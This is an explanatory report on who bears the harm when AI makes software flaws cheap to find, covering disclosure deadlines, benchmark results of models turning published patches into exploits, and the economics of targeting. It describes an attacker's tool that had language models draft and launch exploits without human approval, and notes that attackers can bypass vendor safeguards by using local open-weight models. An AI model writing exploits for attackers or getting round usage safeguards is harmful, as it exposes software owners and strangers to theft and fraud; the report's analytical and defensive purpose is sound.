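# Who bears the harm when AI makes software vulnerabilities cheap to find

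## How does a flaw in software turn into harm, and to whom?

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what a system should forbid, such as reading another person's files or taking control of a machine they do not own. The US government's National Vulnerability Database, on its *Vulnerabilities* page, defines it as a weakness in code that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability when exploited. This means that secrets leak, data changes without permission, or the system stops working.

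Until recently, turning such a flaw into a working attack took experts, and there were few of them. Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that this shortage kept the number of attacks down more than any lack of weak targets did. AI systems now do much of the work at a small fraction of the former cost, both for attackers and for the people who repair software. Cheaper discovery could therefore leave a given household, company or volunteer programmer safer or worse off, depending on who finds a flaw first, who can fix it, how long the fix takes to reach affected machines, and who loses money when it arrives too late.

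### From discovery to repair

In a hypothetical case, a company sells home routers, which connect households to the internet. Households still use both a newer model, which the company supports, and an older one, which it stopped supporting three years ago. A programmer left the same check out of both models' settings pages, so under certain conditions the pages accept commands from someone who has not entered the password.

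A security researcher finds the mistake while going through the newer model's software with an AI tool. She reports it privately to the company and says she will publish the details in 90 days. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, gives the maker time to prepare a fix and a deadline to keep it from putting the work off. An engineer at the company then triages the report by checking whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and whether the company already knew about it. Colleagues write and test a corrected version, and the company releases it as an update with a public notice. The update then has to be installed on each router.

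Different people control different steps in this chain. Anyone with a copy of the software and the right skill or tool can find a flaw, so the company cannot ensure that a friendly researcher finds it first. The company controls triage, the fix and the release. If it ignores the report, the researcher can turn to a coordinator, an organisation that mediates between finders and makers. One of the oldest is CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the work among finder, reporter, vendor, coordinator and deployer, and only the deployer has a task in the final phase. For a router, the deployer is the household, unless the maker built the device to update itself.

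The 90-day wait is a compromise between immediate publication, which would hand the flaw to criminals, and permanent silence, which would let a maker leave it open for years. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), the AI company Anthropic writes that the old norms assumed that fixes move at human speed and that a second person is unlikely to find the same flaw in the meantime. Anthropic considers both assumptions out of date and reports that different parties now find the same flaw more often. For flaws it reports from January 2027, it will wait 30 days if they are serious and 45 days otherwise. Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, is shortening its wait more gradually, from 90 days now to 60 from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028 (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). Software makers had told the team that an abrupt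 cut would put unfixed flaws in attackers' hands while makers were still speeding up their repairs, and that some makers might stop trying to meet a deadline they could not keep.

A shorter deadline presses on the router's maker. It does nothing to hurry the household, which can only start once the maker has finished.

### How the flaw enters the public record

Around the time of the public notice, the flaw receives a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The software's maker, an open-source project or a coordinator may assign the number. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) examined 418,263 CVE records in November 2026 and found evidence of real attacks for about 3,700 of them, fewer than one in a hundred, though attacks on the others may have gone unrecorded.

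A known exploited vulnerability, or KEV, is a flaw with evidence of use in attacks. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and the security company VulnCheck each keep a list of them. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for its list: a CVE number, reliable evidence of use in attacks, and a clear action for owners to take, such as installing an update or removing the product. A failed attempt to exploit the flaw counts as use, even against a honeypot (a decoy machine that researchers set up to attract attackers). Scanning the internet for vulnerable machines and publishing demonstration code do not count.

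Under these rules, a flaw in a small product cannot appear on CISA's list if nobody has given the flaw an identifying number, however many people lose data through it. Listing dates are also weak evidence of when attacks began. Researchers measure the time to exploit, which is the interval between a flaw's publication (or its fix) and its first known use in an attack. But most of the first-use dates that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could collect were the days on which a catalogue listed the flaw. Where a catalogue had added many old flaws in one batch, the attacks had often started years earlier.

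### The attacker's route

An attacker can exploit the router's missing check before or after the maker releases a fix. While no fix exists, the flaw is called a zero-day. Once the flaw is public and the maker has released a fix, it is called an N-day, and attackers can still use it against any router that has not installed the fix.

Definitions of "zero-day" vary. The glossary of the US standards institute, NIST, defines a *zero day attack* as one that exploits a previously unknown vulnerability, while CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists three competing meanings each for a zero-day vulnerability, exploit and attack. For tracing harm, the most useful distinction is whether a fix exists, because once one does, the owner can do something about the flaw other than unplug the device.

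Attackers who exploit N-days don't have to discover the flaw themselves, because comparing a program before and after an update shows where the flaw was. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, judge N-days to be in some ways more dangerous than zero-days for this reason. Geller (2026) reported in *Hackers seize on vulnerable IoT devices to spy, pivot and route traffic* that known flaws with available fixes are by far the biggest risk for connected devices such as cameras and routers.

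The danger lasts for the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and a given system installing it. In open-source software, the gap can start early because the corrected code may sit in a public repository for weeks before users receive the finished update. Some systems are never fixed. CERT/CC calls a flaw a "forever day" if it will stay unpatched indefinitely because the maker has ended support or no longer exists, or because the owner has decided not to install the fix. The older router has such a flaw. It is an end-of-life device, meaning one still in use whose maker no longer issues security updates, and attackers have just learned of the flaw from the update for the newer model, which shares it.

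After learning of the flaw, the attacker builds an exploit, which is working code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause damage. The attacker then locates routers that have the flaw and answer requests from the internet, breaks into them, and makes money from them. The early work needs nobody's cooperation, but other people can interfere with the later steps. An owner can switch off remote management to put the router out of reach, or install the update. Internet providers, banks and the police can make a captured router less profitable.

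Cheap exploits lower only part of the cost of a crime, so how much they matter depends on these later steps. Silvanovich now assumes that no time passes between a fix and the exploitation of the flaw, which she describes as a reasonable though imperfect model of attackers. Xiao and colleagues, who tested how well AI models write exploits from published fixes, think exploit writing has historically been the step with the greatest shortage of skilled people. They also point out that finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection still take time and resources.

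The attacker can make money by renting out the captured routers as proxies, which make a customer's traffic appear to come from an ordinary home. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Proxy Services Exploiting End of Life Routers* (2025) warns that criminals used malware named TheMoon to install proxies on routers that no longer received fixes. When a thief visits a website through such a router, the website records the household's IP address instead of the thief's. An attacker who controls many devices together, known as a botnet, can also use them to flood a website with traffic until it fails.

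### Owner, payer and preventer

In the invented case, the household notices nothing because the router keeps working. A customer of the proxy service uses the household's connection to empty a stranger's bank account. The bank refunds the stranger, and the police trace the theft to the household's address.

"Victim" is too blunt a word here, because the household owns the broken system but the bank pays. The company that left out the check could have prevented the theft, and so could the household, by installing the update, if its router was the newer model. The household does suffer some harm, though most of the money in the story came from somebody else. *How residential proxy networks are hiding hackers in your home* (Whittaker, 2026) describes what can happen to people whose connections criminals rent, often through software hidden in cheap gadgets and apps: the internet provider may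 cut them off, investigators may visit, and other devices in the home become easier to attack.

Security economists have long treated this separation as a cause of insecurity. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security*, observe that systems are particularly prone to fail when the person guarding them is not the person who suffers when they fail. They retell an argument by the economist Hal Varian that a consumer might well spend $20 to stop a virus from wrecking their own hard disk, but not to stop an attack on someone else. Schneier (2016), in *Testimony at the U.S. House of Representatives Joint Hearing*, applied the same reasoning to web cameras and video recorders that attackers had gathered into a botnet. He said that the buyers did not care because their devices still worked and that the sellers had moved on to newer models, and he called the result "invisible pollution".

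Sometimes one party owns what was lost, bears the loss and could have prevented it. A software company that loses its own trade secrets through a mistake in its own code is in this position, so it has a strong reason to spend on security. This is less true of companies that hold other people's data. Murphy and Stone note that a firm that leaks its customers' card numbers is rarely liable for the customers' resulting costs.

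### Adding up the harm

A rough sum makes it possible to compare very different groups of people:

expected harm ≈ (exposed systems × chance of a successful attack on each while exposed × loss per break-in) + spillover harm

A system is exposed if it has the flaw and an attacker can reach it. Spillover harm is loss to anyone other than the owner of the compromised system.

Some made-up numbers for the router show how the harm could be split between owners and strangers. Suppose 60,000 newer routers still lack the update, 100,000 older ones remain in use, and attackers can reach all 160,000. They capture one in ten, or 16,000. The owners of those routers lose $10 each on average, because most notice nothing and a few have to buy a new router, so together they lose $160,000. If each captured router also helps to cause $200 of fraud against strangers, the spillover is $3.2 million, and the owners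 bear less than 5% of the total.

Easier discovery can raise or lower this sum. It raises the chance of a successful attack because attackers have exploits for more flaws and have them sooner. It can also reduce the number of exposed systems when defenders find the flaw first and the fix reaches users. Only the first effect applies to the older router.

The sum gives only an average loss. One exploit can hit every copy of a product in the same week, so a group with a modest expected loss may still face a small chance of a ruinous one. The sum also leaves out the work of defence. Anthropic concedes that shorter deadlines may put more pressure on the people who maintain software, and for an unpaid programmer the hours spent on reports may be a larger burden than any break-in. Finally, losses can be counted twice, because one group's spillover can be another group's direct loss. The bank's refund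 should be counted under routers and not again under attacks on banks.

### Four groups

The chain from flaw to harm runs differently for four groups.

| Group | Who can write the fix | Who installs it | Who tends to lose in a break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-funded software makers, such as Microsoft or Google | The maker's own security staff | Often the maker, through automatic updates | Customers, and the maker itself |
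| Volunteer projects, whose free code other products reuse | A few maintainers, often unpaid | Everyone who has built the code into a product | Users of those products |
| Long-tail software: plugins, small apps and self-hosted tools with few users or developers each | One developer or a small team, who may have moved on | The user, often by hand | The user, and people whose data the user holds |
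| Rarely updated devices, such as routers and cameras | The maker, while support lasts | The owner, if anyone | Strangers whom criminals attack through the device, and to a lesser degree the owner |

These categories overlap. The settings page in the invented router might contain code from a volunteer project, written by a maintainer who has never heard of the router. If that code has a flaw, fixing the project's copy does nothing for the device until the router's maker ships an update. Customers of a wealthy maker can also remain exposed. Murphy and Stone use the term trailing-edge organisations for those with old software, few security staff and slow patching. A small clinic of that kind may run software from the richest company in the industry but install its fixes months late.

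## How cheap has it become to find and exploit flaws?

Working back from a published fix to the flaw it repairs used to take experts weeks. Xiao and colleagues note that 16 of the 25 publicly known flaws (N-days) that the security company Mandiant analysed in 2020 took a month or more to exploit. In their tests at Anthropic, published in June 2026, an AI model did this work within hours, for about $2,000 per exploit. By November Google had found an attacker's tool that does it without human help. The cost of some later steps in an attack has not fallen as much.

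### From a fix to a working exploit

The Anthropic team tested its models on 18 fixes to the Firefox browser and 21 to the Windows kernel, the core of Microsoft's operating system. Firefox's source code is public, but for Windows the models had to work from the compiled program files, which are much harder to read because they lack the names and structure that programmers give their code.

All 18 Firefox fixes concerned the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs the small programs embedded in web pages and is attackers' most common way into a browser. For each fix, a model received the changed lines of code, the name of the component, a severity rating from Firefox's maker, Mozilla, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. The researchers withheld Mozilla's private bug report and the test its programmers wrote to check the fix, since either could have shown how to trigger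 the flaw. The model could run commands and edit files but had no internet access.

A model first had to write a program that crashed the old copy but not the repaired one, which showed that it had found the right flaw. It then had to turn the crash into an exploit. The exploit counted only if it read a random secret from a file that the engine should never be able to reach, and failed to do so on the repaired copy.

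The Windows flaws dated from January and February 2026, after the training data of every model in the test ended. Each one lets someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. The researchers gave the models what an attacker would have on the day of the fix: the program files from before and after it, Microsoft's public notice, and the output of standard tools that partly reconstruct source code and list the functions that changed. The models tested their ideas on a running copy of Windows. To grade an attempt, the researchers ran the model's code from a limited account on a fresh machine and checked whether that account ended up with the highest privileges. They also had a language model rerun the attempt and look for cheating.

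Three of the models compare as follows:

| Model | Firefox exploits (of 18) | Windows crashes (of 21) | Full control of Windows (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 13 | 0 |

Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, off general sale and was sharing it with selected defenders through Project Glasswing. The model produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in usage fees.

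The models Anthropic sold to the public came fairly close at causing crashes but were far behind at building exploits. In several attempts, Opus 4.8 built most of the parts of a Windows exploit but could not combine them into a working one. The public models were improving quickly, though. Opus 4.5 could crash Firefox through 2 of the 18 flaws, and Opus 4.8 could do so through 11.

Mythos Preview was also more reliable. In 50 attempts at each Firefox flaw, it produced the right crash every time for seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and the older Opus 4.6 each did so for only one. An attacker can try again after a failure, but every failure costs money, so a more reliable model is cheaper to use.

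Microsoft publishes a forecast of how likely attackers are to exploit each Windows flaw, which owners can use to decide what to fix first. It had rated 14 of the 21 flaws in the Windows tests as "less likely" or "unlikely" to be exploited. Mythos Preview crashed Windows through 13 of those 14 and took full control through one of the "unlikely" ones. The forecasts are based on human attackers with limited time. AI has eased that limit, so the forecasts are now a weaker reason to postpone updates.

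### What the tests left out

The Firefox exploits worked against the JavaScript engine running on its own, outside the browser. A real browser puts further barriers around the engine, and an attacker usually needs more flaws to get past them. In the Windows exploits, the attacker starts with an account on the machine. An attacker could in principle use a browser flaw to get in and a Windows flaw to take over, but the researchers did not combine the two. They attacked no live targets, and no security staff were watching the test machines.

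Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person working alone can now turn a month's fixes into exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars and without special expertise. Their results support a more modest claim. Exploits for 8 of 21 Windows flaws cost $15,700, and the eight Firefox exploits took about half a day. The operators were security researchers, and they had already built the test machines and automatic checks. A novice would have to build or borrow something similar, though only once.

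The team switched off the safeguards Anthropic uses to try to block malicious use of its public models. A criminal would also have to get around those safeguards or use another model.

Anthropic sells these models and benefits when people think they are powerful, but two tests designed largely by academics support the same conclusion. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report results from May 2026 on both tests in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*.

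ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, tests models on 41 repaired flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine inside Chrome and many other programs. Each model receives a flawed copy of the engine and the fix, and a program scores it on 16 abilities, from reaching the flaw to running arbitrary code inside the engine's process. All the models could reach the flaws. Mythos Preview got the top score on 21 of the 41, and no other model did so in the standard set-up. One other entry did so on two flaws with the help of proprietary software. Anthropic ran the tests on its own models, and Lee and Brumley then checked the records.

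Lee singled out one exploit that worked almost every time, whereas the publicly known exploits for the same flaw depended on luck. He had once discussed its approach with the author of an earlier exploit, but they had dropped the idea as too complex. For an attacker who may get only one try at a target, a reliable exploit is far more useful than one that often fails.

ExploitGym, led from the University of California, Berkeley, and three other institutions, is much broader. Its 898 repaired flaws come from V8, the Linux kernel and many open-source projects. With two hours per task and some standard protections switched off, Mythos Preview ran unauthorized code through the intended flaw in 157 tasks, about one in six, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. In another 69 tasks it succeeded through a different route. The benchmark counts those separately because it is meant to measure the ability to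 exploit a given flaw, but the distinction would not matter to an attacker.

These figures all date from May and June 2026, so they are better read as a lower bound for December. Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to twelve months, a period that began in late November.

### Attackers build the same machine

In May 2026 Google announced in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that it had for the first time found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the flaw.

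Six months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a tool aimed at N-days in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) of 16 November. Riley (2026) explains how it worked in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*. Google's analysts found the tool, named exploit_agent, on a server that its operator had left exposed. It continually compared the code of popular web applications before and after each announced fix. When the comparison pointed to a likely flaw, the tool had a language model draft an exploit and then launched it without human approval. The server also held victims' data, and the operator seems to have been most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. As recently as September, Google had reported seeing no fully autonomous attack system in use against real targets.

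The analysts also suggest that one reason to start from a published fix is that it gives the model a limited amount of material to work through, whereas a search for unknown flaws has no obvious end. Every model in the Anthropic tests had the same advantage, since each began with a fix.

Exploit_agent could call on several leading commercial models and on others that ran on the operator's own equipment. Models run locally are generally open-weight, meaning anyone can download their files. No company can monitor or refuse requests to a model that a criminal runs on their own equipment, so safeguards like Anthropic's do not apply. Such models were on the server, but they may have handled only simpler jobs, such as sorting through changes, rather than writing the working exploits.

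Mid-priced commercial models offer some guide to what cheaper systems could do by mid-2026. Sonnet 4.6, which cost less to run than the Opus models of its generation, located and triggered most of these flaws from the fixes alone. It crashed Windows through 13 of them, as many as Opus 4.7 did, but got no further than crashes. If cheap open-weight models follow a similar path, they will make it easy to confirm that a flaw exists before they make it easy to take over the machine.

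Two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, give some idea of how quickly exploits can be written outside the laboratory. Attackers were already using the flaws as zero-days in late August 2026. Riley reports that security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day of the flaws becoming public. A wider campaign followed on the fourth day, and analysts believe its operators also wrote their exploits with AI.

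### The steps that still cost effort

Once attackers have an exploit, they can now find targets mostly by running software. Exploit_agent attacked websites as soon as it had something to try. Another attacker adapted PentAGI, a free AI system meant for authorised break-in tests, and spent about six weeks scanning organisations in Asia for weaknesses. Choosing which reachable victims are worth pursuing further is harder to automate, at least when the attacker cares who they are.

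Attackers also now move through live networks faster. In one organisation breached through PaperCut, the intruders gained control of an administrator account for the whole network within minutes of getting in. By late October Google and its subsidiary Mandiant were publishing repair advice specifically for attacks that use AI systems built for security testing, which Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) calls "machine-speed intrusions".

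Such systems are conspicuous, however. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked intrusions by autonomous agents for the security company Palo Alto Networks and found that the agents used ordinary tools and left distinctive traces. Google likewise considers AI systems that run without restraint easier to detect for now. That helps a bank with an overnight security team, but not a school or small clinic where nobody reads the logs.

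Of the steps in an attack, making money has the least evidence of a fall in cost. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports a case described by Google in which attackers used AI agents to take over a cloud system and then plan, build and run a mass theft of login details, all in under six hours. To make money, someone still has to sell the stolen logins or use them for fraud.

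Attacks on smart contracts can skip this last step. These contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold cryptocurrency and pay it out by fixed rules, so an exploit can send the money straight to the attacker. Xiao, Killian and colleagues used this to measure the cost of the whole attack. In October 2025 they ran an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, using a simulated copy of the blockchain. The runs cost $3,476 in total, or $1.22 per contract. The agent found two contracts from which it could take a total of $3,694.

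That leaves a profit of only $109 per exploit. Most of the money was spent running the agent on contracts where it found nothing, and a thief could save much of it by screening out unpromising contracts first. The researchers also expected the cost of each run to fall.

The same team had a second test, with much larger sums, that used contracts real thieves had already robbed. Cheng and colleagues later updated it with 12 thefts from 2026. Mythos Preview exploited all 12, for a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. The gap between $35 million and $3,694 comes partly from better models and partly from the choice of contracts, since those 12 were already known to be vulnerable and to hold a lot of money. In the 2025 data, the amount stolen depended mainly on how much money a contract held, and the complexity of the flaw made no clear difference. Even where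 cashing out is automatic, an attacker therefore has to find the few targets that hold enough money to be worth robbing.

### Do hard flaws keep their price?

In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Vlcek disputes what some people in the industry now claim, that AI has made discovery a commodity anyone can buy at a low and uniform price. He concludes that customers need discoveries nobody else has. That is also the sales pitch of AISLE, the company he writes for, which sells AI tools for finding and fixing flaws.

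Vlcek grants that it has become cheap to find shallow flaws, especially in code that nobody had examined seriously, and to reproduce exploits for flaws that are already public. But he argues that if AI were flooding the market with good exploits, prices would have dropped, and instead they have risen. Brokers who buy secret exploits, often to resell them to governments, paid at most $1.5 million for one in 2016 and $2.5 million in 2019. They now pay $7 million to $9 million for the most valuable, such as a method of taking over a modern smartphone without its owner touching anything.

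He attributes the rise to exclusivity. A secret flaw is valuable while few people know of it, but if everyone puts the same question to the same few public models, everyone gets the same flaws and they lose their value at once. The smart-contract experiment provides a small example. A real attacker independently exploited one of the two flaws the agent found, four days after the agent did, and took about $1,000.

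Exploit prices are weaker evidence than Vlcek suggests, because most of the increase came before AI could write serious exploits. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, cite the 2024 price list of one broker, Crowdfense, which offered up to $7 million for iPhone exploits, $3 million for Chrome and $3.5 million for Apple's Safari browser. Vlcek puts Chrome and Safari at $3 million each today. Since 2024, the highest price on the market has risen by less than a third, while Chrome's price has not changed and Safari's has fallen slightly. These are advertised maximums, possibly from different buyers, so the small changes mean little and are not evidence that prices have collapsed or that AI has pushed them up.

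Price is a poor measure of what an exploit costs to make. According to Pesoli and colleagues, it also depends on, among other things, how useful the exploit is to the buyer, how scarce it is, the legal risk, and whether the buyer has a cheaper way to achieve the same end. Phone makers have also kept making their products harder to exploit, which pushes prices up whatever the effect of AI. And in mid-2026, the model that was best at writing exploits was available only to organisations that Anthropic had chosen. These were few and mostly defenders, so their access to the model would not bring down prices on a secret market.

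The word "discovery" also hides some of the disagreement. Pesoli and colleagues separate a candidate, which is a model's suspicion that a flaw exists, from a confirmed flaw, and both of these from an exploit that works under real conditions. They calculate the cost of a confirmed flaw in this way:

cost per confirmed flaw = (cost of generating candidates + cost of checking them) ÷ number of candidates that prove real

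Suppose a model produces 1,000 candidate flaws for $5,000, an expert paid $100 an hour takes half an hour to check each one, and one in ten is real. The candidates cost $5 each to produce, but checking them all costs $50,000, which brings the cost of each confirmed flaw to $550. The model's search accounts for only $50 of that.

Checking takes little effort, however, when a machine can do it. The Anthropic researchers could confirm an exploit automatically because they had a flawed copy and a repaired one to compare, and anyone who works from a published fix has the same pair. This may be as important as the models' skill in explaining why N-days were the first flaws to become cheap to exploit. Defenders also get some benefit, since a working exploit proves that a report deserves attention.

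Vlcek's own evidence also suggests that hard flaws are less protected than his argument requires. He mentions a customer whose security team built its own search system on general AI models and found flaws that every specialist vendor had missed. People with ordinary models and some engineering skill can therefore find flaws that specialists miss, and criminals can hire engineers. Riley's description of exploit_agent suggests that at least one criminal already builds such systems.

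Vlcek's more doubtful claim, for the question of who gets hurt, is that a flaw every tool can find is worth roughly nothing because defenders everywhere close it within days. This is plausible for a browser that updates itself, but false for end-of-life devices and organisations that are slow to patch. Attackers can still use a widely known flaw against both, even though no broker would buy it. The operator of exploit_agent stole data using flaws of this sort.

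Vlcek's examples of ruinous flaws support the same conclusion. One is the flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, which led to break-ins at thousands of organisations. He calls it an ordinary type of mistake in unglamorous code. It did so much damage because of where the program was installed and because the attackers knew of the flaw first. How hard it was to find mattered little, so whichever side searched first could plausibly have found it, even with a search that catches only the easier mistakes. Small and neglected products are full of code that nobody has examined seriously, and Vlcek agrees that finding flaws there has become cheap.

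## Why would cheaper attacks reach victims who were not worth attacking before?

Millions of people neglect basic security and never lose anything to criminals. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research attributed much of this to attackers' costs. Herley argues in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) that a profit-seeking criminal leaves a weak target alone if robbing it would cost more than it brings in. When AI lowers that cost, some of these targets become worth attacking even though nothing about them has changed.

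The rule for a single attack is:

an attack pays if chance of success × take > cost of the attack

It makes sense for an attacker with a 10% chance of collecting $50,000 to spend up to $5,000 on the attack. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley counts the work of finding a suitable victim and turning access into cash as part of the cost, and considers cost the main limit on attackers.

### Attacks on everyone and attacks on someone

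Herley classifies attacks by how their cost grows with the number of people attacked. An attack is scalable if doubling that number adds very little to the cost. Mass phishing emails are scalable, and so are worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. Herley told a 2010 workshop that a scalable attacker should attack everyone as often as possible, because income rises in proportion to the number of people attacked while cost rises more slowly, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*.

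Scalable attacks earn little per victim. Herley cites a market in which buyers paid $100 to $180 for a thousand compromised computers in rich countries, or 10 to 18 cents each. These attacks are also easy to notice, so they attract both defenders and rival criminals.

Other attacks take work on each victim, such as researching an employee to write a convincing email or steering an intrusion through a company's network. The attacker then needs victims worth far more than average, and there are few of those. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) give the example of a dog's name, which may occasionally open a bank account. Finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

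The rare good targets are also hard to recognise from outside. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker can afford 20 attempts for each success. By Herley's calculation, the attacker needs some visible sign that is 500 times as common among good targets as among everyone else. From the figures he cites, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common in women with breast cancer as in women without it. If each attempt costs a tenth as much, the attacker can afford 200 per success, and the sign need only be 50 times as common.

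AI could also make work on each victim so cheap that it no longer limits the number of victims. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue that attackers have always had to choose between a crude attack on millions and a careful attack on one, and that language models remove the need to choose. They tested this on half a million emails from employees of Enron, the failed energy company, which stood in for the files on a captured computer. A standard tool for spotting sensitive data found just over 300 passwords, and nearly a third of what it flagged was wrong. A language model found more than 600, with under 5% wrong. It also found private matters that a criminal could use for blackmail, such as an executive's affair.

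The standard tool processed the emails for $1.50, while the cheapest language models, which searched better, cost $60 to $100. The researchers estimated that the extra spending was worthwhile if each password brought in more than about 40 cents. They expected model prices to keep falling, which would eventually make such searches profitable even where they were not yet.

Finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it costs the same whether a product has 10,000 users or 10 million. If it costs $100,000, an attack on all 10,000 users of a small product has to bring in more than $10 per user to make a profit. At the $2,000 or so that Xiao and colleagues spent on each Windows exploit, that threshold falls to 20 cents. For a product with 10 million users, the same fall in cost saves only about a cent per user. Cheaper exploits therefore make the most difference to whether small products are worth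 attacking. Expensive exploits never protected small firms that run popular products in this way, because an attacker can spread the cost over all the product's other users.

### When the cost falls tenfold

An invented example shows which targets become worth attacking when costs fall. Suppose there are 100,000 possible targets and every attack has a 10% chance of success. The take from a successful attack ranges from $1,000 to $50 million and follows a Pareto distribution, which has many small values and a few very large ones. The exponent, which sets how quickly large takes become rare, is 1. The share of targets with a take of at least *x* dollars is then almost exactly 1,000 ÷ *x*, so one in ten offers $10,000 or more and one in a hundred offers $100,000 or more.

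| | Attack costs $5,000 | Attack costs $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest take worth pursuing | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Targets worth attacking | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Total take at stake | about $690 million | about $920 million |
| Average take per target | about $345,000 | about $46,000 |
| Successful attacks | 200 | 2,000 |
| Attackers' income | about $69 million | about $92 million |
| Attackers' spending | $10 million | $10 million |

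The total take at stake is what attackers would collect if they succeeded against every target worth attacking:

total take at stake ≈ 100,000 × $1,000 × ln(50,000,000 ÷ smallest take worth pursuing)

With an exponent of 1, every tenfold range of takes holds the same amount of money, here about $230 million. When an attack costs $5,000, targets in three of these ranges are worth attacking, from $50,000 to $50 million. If the cost falls to $500, so are the 18,000 targets in the range from $5,000 to $50,000, whose average take is less than $13,000. The number of targets worth attacking grows tenfold, while the money at stake grows by a third.

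The size of the effect depends on the exponent, which has no agreed value. With an exponent of 1.5, which would make large takes rarer, the same fall in cost would increase the number of targets about thirtyfold, from about 280 to about 8,900, but would only about triple the money at stake, from about $41 million to about $133 million. With either exponent, most of the newly exposed targets are small.

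### Too few skilled attackers

Under the break-even rule, attackers carry out every attack that pays. In practice, they may lack the people to do so. Chauvin (2026), in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, points out that many low- and medium-value targets may have been worth more than an attack on them would cost. But skilled attackers were scarce and spent their time on the targets with the highest returns.

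In the example, suppose attackers have enough skilled people for only 500 attacks a year. They will choose the 500 best targets, those that would yield more than about $200,000 each, and leave alone another 1,500 that would have been profitable. Cheaper exploits would not expose those 1,500 as long as each attack still takes up a skilled person's time. If AI does the skilled work as well as cutting the cost to $500, the number of targets under attack rises fortyfold, from 500 to 20,000. Without the shortage of skilled people, the same fall in cost would raise the number tenfold, from 2,000 to 20,000.

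Murphy and Stone infer a shortage of skilled attackers partly from the internal workings of Conti, a ransomware gang that was advertising skilled jobs. (Ransomware locks up a victim's files until the victim pays.) They think many people who could attack companies prefer a well-paid lawful job that uses the same skills. Chauvin reports that in 2025 about 4,000 newly published flaws received the top severity rating, while CISA added about 240 flaws to its list of those used in attacks. He attributes most of this gap to attackers' lack of time.

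That comparison probably overstates the shortage. CISA lists only attacks it has evidence of, and many severe flaws are in products that few people use. A gang that already has a good exploit for a common product may not need another. The two counts are consistent with a shortage of labour but cannot show how large it is.

### The case of the trailing-edge organisation

Murphy and Stone apply this reasoning to trailing-edge organisations, which are slow to install fixes. Spending little on security may have been a reasonable risk for them, because attackers rarely came. Most steps in an attack needed a person, few people had the training, and those who did risked arrest. Murphy and Stone expect AI to weaken all three constraints. An agent can run an attack by itself, a chatbot can coach a novice, and attackers leave fewer traces of personal habits, such as working hours and reused code, that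 help investigators recognise repeat offenders.

The point about arrest is the least certain. Palo Alto Networks found that AI agents leave distinctive traces, but these may not identify who ran the agent.

Their two main examples are also weaker evidence for the economic argument than for the harm that slow patching causes, since neither attack began because a small target had become cheap enough to rob. One is the 2017 breach of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had overlooked one old server when it installed a fix. Equifax held records on about 148 million Americans, so it was never a low-value target, and Murphy and Stone attribute the breach to Chinese state hackers, who may not have been after money. The other is the WannaCry worm of the same year, which the US government attributed to North Korea and whose purpose remains unclear.

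Murphy and Stone consider the objection that AI also helps defenders, for example by writing fixes faster. They reply that the main delay was in customers installing fixes, since software makers already met Google's deadline for 96.9% of the flaws its Project Zero team reported to them. They have more hope for tools that list every device and program a company runs, which could have found Equifax's forgotten server, and for tools that spot intruders in network traffic. They expect defenders to eventually gain a decisive advantage in spotting intruders. But each organisation has to fit such tools to its own mixture of old systems and pay to run them, which the organisations in question already struggle to do.

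It might also be rational for a company to put off spending on security until attackers turn up. Murphy and Stone reply that if many companies wait, they will all try to hire from the same short supply of security staff at once. Repairs also take years, and Equifax had spent two years on a modernisation plan before its breach without reaching several of its goals. Finally, a breach harms customers and the public. Harm to others gives a company no selfish reason to spend, and Murphy and Stone use this point mainly to argue for government action.

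Another objection is that criminals deliberately avoid doing so much damage that a government has to respond. Murphy and Stone think this restraint will be harder to maintain when there are more attackers. They also doubt that attackers can judge the damage in advance, citing the 2021 attack on the Colonial fuel pipeline, whose alleged perpetrators said they had not meant to cause shortages.

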